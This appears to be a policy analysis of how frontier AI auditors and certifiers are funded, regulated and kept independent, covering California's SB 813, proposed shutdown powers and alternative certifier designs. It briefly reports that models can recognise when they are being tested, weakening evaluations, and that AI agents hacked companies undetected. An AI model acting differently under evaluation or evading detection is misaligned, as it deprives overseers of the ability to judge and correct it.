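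After an audit, the auditor must give the company a signed report that explains the results and lists any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. The law doesn't require anyone to publish this report. The auditor must keep its records for ten years and may not stop employees from reporting its misconduct to the state. If the agency finds a violation, it can refer the case to the attorney general. It can also remove the auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

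### SB 813 and independent verification organisations

The Government Operations Agency will also decide which auditors can become IVOs. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires it to consider at least an applicant's ability to assess AI risks, its technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider grounds including conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO may hold a developer's secrets.

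An IVO may still accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. A developer could therefore pay $2 million for an assessment, but it couldn't offer $1 million plus another $1 million if the model passes. It could still hire a different IVO the following year. An IVO that expected to do the same job for five years could lose $8 million in fees over the remaining four because of a strict first report, without anyone breaking the rule.

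SB 813 is less clear about free computing and office space. One criterion is that an IVO have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Transluce's unpaid pilot relies on OpenAI's computing and workspace, and the agency's criteria will have to settle whether such support counts as operational dependence. Counting it could rule out the kind of embedded assessment that developers have recently promised, while allowing it would let an assessor rely on a developer for nearly everything except money.

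IVOs must disclose more about their funding than ordinary registered auditors do. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding sources that bear on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted report for five years. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so a new donor in the second month could go unreported for most of a year.

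These rules would not stop an IVO from changing its legal form. If a non-profit IVO moved its assessments into a company and sold shares, as UL did, it would probably have to report the change, and the agency could reconsider its designation. But SB 813 doesn't make conversion a reason to revoke the designation.

### The value of an audit in court

SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models under an early version. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. By January 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission that would designate IVOs. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis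 of that version, *SB 813* (2026), lists the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source.

The legislature kept the IVOs but dropped the commission and the presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

This affects certifiers as well as developers. For example, suppose a developer faces a $100 million claim and has a 40% chance of losing.

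| Legal effect of a certificate or audit | Chance of losing | Expected cost | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | $40m | nothing |
| Evidence a court may consider | 35% | $35m | $5m |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 20% | $20m | $20m |

A presumption would have given many developers a reason to seek certification without any law requiring it. It would also have made undeserved certificates more valuable, and the most lenient certifier could have sold the most of them. Compared with a presumption, the enacted rule reduces both the demand for audits and certifiers' incentive to make them lenient.

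A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes the phrase as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour. An audit could also count against the developer. For example, an injured person could tell the court that the developer had ignored an auditor's warning that a shutdown system didn't work. SB 813 doesn't limit the rule to audits by IVOs or require the developer to have passed the audit.

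### The deadlines in Newsom's order

Nine days after signing the laws, California Governor Newsom told the agency to carry them out sooner. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules for becoming an IVO | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
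| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Bar unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

The order sets a December 2027 date for the register, though Mondaq's summary gives May in one place and December in another. The order cannot change the date of the ban, so registration will be optional for auditors for about 13 months. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. If the agency misses a deadline in 2027, only the later dates in the statutes will bind it.

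### California's November recommendations

The same order asked the agency for advice on stronger laws, including whether to place IVOs inside frontier developers' offices and have them verify the developers' safety reports and a "kill switch" that could shut a model down. The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November 2026, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom released it two days later. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

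The recommendations would make audits mandatory for developers. The state would set minimum safety standards, and IVOs would turn these into tests and run them while a developer trained, tested and released a model. IVOs would need a state licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or expertise. Developers would have to give IVOs enough access to do the work, and IVOs would give regulators their unredacted findings. That would go well beyond OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors.

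The agency also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, so the pressure on it presumably comes from needing to be invited back. Central payment would do little to relieve that pressure, but assignment by the state would help because a developer could no longer keep out an assessor whose last report it disliked.

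Another recommendation would add a surcharge to the fees developers pay their auditors. Unlike the PCAOB's levy, the surcharge would fund CalCompute, a public computing project. If it were 5%, a developer that spent $10 million on audits would pay another $500,000, none of which would go to the auditors. The surcharge would also make each extra day of auditing slightly more expensive, which is a drawback if the state wants developers to buy more auditing. Assessors might benefit indirectly if they could use CalCompute instead of computing donated by developers.

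State officials would gain the power to order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. A developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey in the meantime. An IVO's findings could supply that evidence, which makes the IVO's independence more important and gives developers a much stronger reason to want a lenient IVO than a bad report alone would.

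None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His promise, as CalMatters quotes it, does not mention auditors. Wiblin, who is campaigning for the plan, argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the politics are favourable, because Democrats hold more than two-thirds of seats in both houses and the Assembly speaker has called AI safety a top priority. He also warns that companies could challenge the plan in court.

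### Illinois and the federal government

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, was the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a legal review published in July. This requirement would guarantee auditors some work, whereas California has so far concentrated on who is fit to do it. A developer under both states' laws could not assume that one audit would serve for both, because California's register covers audits of compliance with "state law", which presumably means California's own.

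The bipartisan Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft in Congress in mid-2026, would require third-party audits. It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which could displace much of what California and Illinois have done. Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that Congress was very unlikely to override state AI laws before its new members took their seats, but he names no source.

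The federal government has also offered to examine models itself. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Officials use classified tests of the models' cybersecurity abilities to decide which ones qualify. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

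The federal centre for testing AI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is small and exposed to political pressure. It receives $10 million a year, less than 3% of the PCAOB's 2026 budget, and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear this will let politics influence the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

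The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on the companies instead. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety, but the Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A meeting in December set dates for the auditors, which should at least make broken promises easier to notice. If each company hires its own auditor, however, the Accord will not change the client-pays model, in which the audited company pays the auditor.

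### FINRA as a model for the AI industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a frontier AI body modelled on FINRA. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning one of their own.

Anonymous sources told the technology publication The Information that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and have considered several well-known people for chief executive. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report without having verified it independently. According to later reports, the body's main tasks would be to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors.

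The companies originally wanted federal supervision, according to the same report. They changed course after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The body they now plan would therefore lack some of the features that give FINRA its power.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | No law requires it |
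| Government supervisor | SEC | None |
| Source of money | Mainly brokers' fees | Unconfirmed |
| Penalties | Fines and expulsion | Not yet set out |

Unlike a broker expelled from FINRA, a developer expelled from the Standards Authority could stay in business, unless customers or insurers insisted on membership. The Standards Authority would also lack the kind of backing INPO gets from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because no American agency can yet shut down an AI model.

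A wholly private body would avoid some of FINRA's constitutional problems, because it would not punish anyone under federal law. But its power to certify auditors would create a conflict of interest, because the companies being audited would control, or at least have founded, the body that decides who is fit to audit them. They could use that power to exclude strict auditors as well as careless ones.

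The Standards Authority could also influence auditors through California's laws. SB 813 requires the state to consider existing standards when it writes the criteria for IVOs, including standards published by AI developers and auditing organisations. The working groups that advise the state must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. If the Standards Authority publishes its rules for auditors before May 2027, California could use them as a starting point for its own.

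## How well each legal form would bind a certifier of frontier AI

California's new laws let the founders of a frontier AI certifier choose its legal form. Classification societies and electrical testers developed their legal forms while serving thousands of clients. A frontier AI certifier would have perhaps half a dozen clients, and would need each one's cooperation to see most of the evidence.

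### Pressures specific to this market

UL Solutions has more than 80,000 customers, but if five AI developers shared a certifier's costs equally, each would supply 20% of its income. The EU does not let a ship classification society depend substantially on one commercial enterprise for revenue, and an AI certifier funded by fees could hardly meet that rule.

Developers also control access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member, said evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want developers to "let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Even assessors who are let in may lack evidence. OpenAI's outside investigators had trouble getting the full dataset and could not query the model involved, according to the Hindustan Times editorial *Companies need to prove their safety measures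 work*.

Even assessors that refuse fees depend partly on developers if they accept donated computing. METR, for example, uses its free access for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing it would affect all three.

Developers can also hire assessors away. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say that people able to test frontier AI properly have increasingly moved to private companies, which pay more than government. Koivula and Tlaie write that assessors who come from developers usually can't sell their shares for a certain period.

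A certificate could be worth far more to a developer than the certifier's fee. Connecticut's new AI law sets up a pilot in which certification would help companies in court, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Certificates could also affect share sales. In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to a New York Times report cited in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. If being refused a certificate cut that valuation by 1%, shareholders would lose about $20 billion.

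What assessors must test also keeps changing. According to Apollo Research, tests of finished models have become less reliable, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as testers move from single models to groups of AI agents. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A certifier therefore has to return often, and the developer has another chance to restrict access at each visit.

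### What one refusal costs

In a hypothetical example, a certifier needs $100 million a year to assess five developers of equal size. It refuses to certify a model from one of them, Developer A. Developer A then retaliates in any way it can.

| Source of the $100m | Cost of the refusal to the certifier | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fees of $20m from each developer | $20m a year | The other four could also leave |
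| $85m from donors, and $3m of computing from each developer | $3m a year | Developer A can refuse access |
| A compulsory levy of $20m on each developer | Nothing | All five can lobby for a smaller levy |
| Insurers | Nothing | Insurers may want Developer A's business |

The levy protects the certifier fully only if the law fixes the total amount collected. If each of five developers owes $20 million and the refusal drives Developer A out of the market, the certifier still loses $20 million. If the law instead fixes the total at $100 million, the other four pay $25 million each.

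Insurers could want the certifier to grant or refuse a certificate, depending on the claims they expect. Suppose they will cover Developer A only if it has a certificate, and it would pay a premium of $60 million. If its unsafe model would lead to expected claims of $90 million, a refusal saves the insurers $30 million. But if they have capped their cover so that expected claims are only $40 million, a refusal costs them $20 million, and they would prefer a lenient certifier.

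Now Developer A offers the certifier $30 million a year for safety advice that would cost $18 million to provide. If the certifier accepts, Developer A can threaten to take away $12 million of surplus each year, even if a levy pays for all the certification work. Separately, an investor offers $1 billion for the whole business.

| Restriction | Consulting offer | Buyout offer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-distribution constraint | Allows it | Allows it, but the charity must keep the money for its purpose |
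| Ban on selling advice | Stops it | Allows it |
| Asset lock | Allows it | Allows it at full market value |
| Outside trustee's veto over any sale of the business | Allows it | Stops it unless the trustee agrees |
| Statute that limits the body's work and forbids its sale | Stops it | Stops it |

Developer A could also weaken the certifier without buying it, by hiring its 20 best assessors. At $2 million each, this would cost $40 million, or 4% of the investor's offer. None of the restrictions in the table would prevent this, so the certifier would need a stricter rule on later employment than California's.

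### Non-profits funded by fees or donations

A non-profit that charges developers has no shareholders pressing it for profit, but one refusal to certify can still cost it a fifth of its income. Like UL, it would probably move its business into a company and later sell shares. It would have more reason to than UL had, because it competes with AI developers for staff and would want to offer employees shares. Investors are already interested in the field. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for AI models, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

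Donations remove the pressure that comes with relying on fees, and large sums now seem possible. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so the figures are not directly comparable.

A donor-funded certifier is still weak against a developer that withholds access or computing power, and it could come to depend on one large donor. The most likely change is that its work outgrows its donations and its board starts charging developers, much as Consumer Reports started selling licences. Some assessors already accept such payments. Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, directly for embedded evaluation, although Anthropic has said publicly that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

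### A membership body funded by developers

AI developers could set up a certifier together and pay it dues, as nuclear operators do with INPO. If members fixed their dues for several years, no single member could quickly punish the certifier for an unfavorable verdict. Members acting together could still weaken the standard or shrink the budget.

INPO's members accept harsh criticism partly because an accident at one plant could close all the others. AI developers have some of the same incentive, since a disaster caused by one could bring restrictions on the rest. But they compete for customers much more directly than most nuclear operators did when INPO was founded, and some might gain business if a rival failed an assessment. A membership body of AI developers could therefore be too strict with newcomers and too lenient about risky practices that all its members share.

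To reduce the members' influence, Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million when they wrote. Five companies would raise $50 million to $250 million, which could cover the invented certifier's whole budget.

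A developer could stop paying these contributions unless a law required them. The risk of losing money is also the most likely reason for a membership body to change. If its largest member threatened to leave, the others would have to relax the rules or cover the missing dues.

### A mutual owned by insurers

Insurers that cover AI developers could own a certifier jointly. Developers could not cut its funding, and the insurers would lose money if it approved an unsafe model. For harm that the insurers cover, this gives them a stronger reason to want accurate verdicts than any other design does. It gives them little reason to care about harm that their policies exclude or that exceeds their coverage limits.

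Insurers are already trying to exclude some of this harm from their cover. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tech Policy Press. The certifier would therefore probably change through its owners' insurance policies. The owners could narrow their cover each year until they had nothing to lose from the worst risks, without changing the certifier's charter.

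Developers could instead insure each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that they might form a mutual insurer if each were partly liable for the others' catastrophic failures. Many large American law firms have formed mutuals despite competing with each other. Having only five members would help the developers supervise one another, but it would spread losses poorly, since a $10 billion claim would cost each member $2 billion.

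### A levy-funded body created by statute

A statute could fund a certifier through a levy with a fixed total, give it a right to inspect developers and ban it from other work. In the invented example, such a body could refuse the certificate without losing income, and the law would stop it from accepting either offer. Of the five designs, this one best resists pressure from individual developers. The right to inspect matters as much as the levy, because without it even a fully funded certifier would depend on developers' goodwill to see their training records.

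The main weakness of a statutory certifier is its exposure to political pressure. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, says that officials dismissed the new head of the federal AI testing centre within days of the appointment, and that the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a period of serious concern about new models. The centre is not funded by a levy, but the PCAOB's experience suggests that a levy would not prevent this kind of interference. A statutory certifier would most likely change as the PCAOB has, through new leaders and a smaller budget rather than repeal.

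Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the board's members. This would make it harder for one president to take control of the body, but the body would also be harder to create because the governments would have to agree.

Compulsory assessment can also encourage companies to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors may then find it harder to win support for deeper changes inside a company. An inspector with legal powers can demand documents but still depends on engineers to explain them.

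### The case for public inspectors

Governments could examine frontier AI themselves instead of leaving the work to a private body. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. They scored each on four features:

- how much harm an accident could do to outsiders
- how uncertain the risks were
- how costly it was to check a company's claims
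- how sensitive the necessary information was

Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries that scored high on these features, such as aviation, and in industries with few companies. Private auditors did more where risks were lower and there were many products to check, as with radio devices. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check companies' governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to a model. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, funded by a mix of taxes and industry fees.

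The study shows how governments have divided the work but, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, it did not measure which arrangements worked best. Public inspectors can also fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission missed the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor lid, even though the argument for public inspection is strongest in industries like nuclear power.

The argument about sensitive information is more convincing. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Governments already have security clearances and classified facilities that would be expensive for a small charity to copy.

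Governments can also hire the necessary people. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the American government to examine every covered developer from the start, with private verifiers only adding to its work. That would solve the problem of developers paying the people who examine them, but the government agency would still be exposed to political pressure unless Congress also protected its budget and leaders.

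### The case for compulsory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of hiring their own verifiers. Insurers would then risk their own capital on their judgment of how safe a developer is.

Another post by the Institute for Law & AI uses fire insurance to explain why this might work. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner has little reason to pay for their benefit, while a company that insures the whole street does have a reason. Similarly, an insurer covering several developers might pay for safety research that all of them could use.

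However, insurers would first need to know what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still did not develop good ways to verify customers' security. A law requiring developers to buy insurance would not give insurers the knowledge to price it. Insurers would still need certifiers with access to the developers, and would have to decide who pays those certifiers.

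Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. For disasters, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on "effective compute", a measure of computing that adjusts for improvements in efficiency. This would give the programme a steady income, but a developer could pay the same fee as a much more careful one with an equally large training run. To reward care, the fee would also need to depend on inspection results.

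### Separate funding for standards and evaluation

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work and its funding into three parts. Neutral donors or governments would pay for the safety standards, with no money from AI companies. The companies would fund shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations, perhaps by combining a national security research group with a civil rights organisation.

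This would prevent the kind of conflict between standards and testing that exists at UL. It would do less to protect the evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues do not fully specify who would pay them, though they say agreements with developers should combine funding and access for several years.

Long agreements would reduce the certifier's incentive to be lenient. If Developer A in the invented example had agreed to pay $20 million a year and give full access for five years, the certifier could refuse a certificate in the first year and lose nothing until the sixth. But the incentive would return as renewal approached, unless someone other than the developer decided whether to renew.

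The shared tools could also give developers some influence over the results. A company that helps build a test knows more than others about what it can detect. Evaluators would need to be able to change the tools and keep some tests secret.

### The case for competing private certifiers

Fathom, the non-profit behind California's SB 813, wants governments to set safety goals and license competing private organisations to check that they are met. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government cannot keep up with the technology and that industry cannot be trusted to judge itself. Under an earlier version of the plan, certified developers would have lost their protection in court if they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the state could have revoked a negligent certifier's licence.

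The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire certifiers. Under this approach, developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl objects that competition would reward speed and low prices over safety. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take bundles of loans to another rating agency if the first would not give them the top rating. The agencies earned their fees immediately, and any penalty came years later. Scholl also notes that an accounting firm for the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was fined only $745,000, and that governments have avoided closing large accounting firms because so few remain.

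A licence deters leniency only if the certifier expects to lose more than it gains. Let G be the profit from keeping a client by being lenient, L the value of the licence, and p the chance that leniency leads to losing it. Considering money alone, leniency pays when

G > p × L

If leniency keeps a client worth $40 million in profit and the licence is worth $200 million, the regulator must make the chance of losing the licence greater than 20%. It can raise that chance by repeating a sample of the tests, as researchers did in Gujarat. It can also reduce the gain from leniency by assigning certifiers to developers.

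Competing ship classification societies do well on the defects that port inspectors can recheck, so competition need not ruin a certifier. AI certification might also keep much of the value of competition if certifiers competed to develop better tests while the state decided which developers each one assessed.

### Whether strict bans would leave enough assessors

Strict rules could exclude too many of the few people able to do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees focused on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC.

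The problem comes mainly from rules about people. Suppose there are 300 qualified assessors, of whom 120 once worked for a developer and 60 left one within the past year. A ban on anyone who has ever worked for a developer would leave 180. A rule that bars people from assessing a former employer for a year after they leave would let all 300 work, though 60 of them could not assess one developer each. The narrower rule would still need to require assessors to sell their shares in developers. A stock market listing such as Anthropic's would eventually make those shares easier to sell.

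Barring assessors from working for developers after they leave costs money, because it makes the job less attractive. If the hypothetical certifier paid each of 100 assessors an extra $200,000 a year to accept this restriction, it would spend $20 million, a fifth of its budget. A certifier funded by a secure levy could plan for that expense more easily than one funded by donations.

The supply of assessors can also grow. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships for people who agree to work in evaluation, and stable careers that do not lead automatically to a job at a developer. Both would take time, so a new certifier might have to start with assessors who recently worked for developers and tighten its rules as more people qualify.

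Fear of lawsuits could reduce the supply further. Developers are far richer than auditors, so an auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest systems in case a developer sued over a damaging report. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection only for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, because complete immunity would also protect careless auditors.
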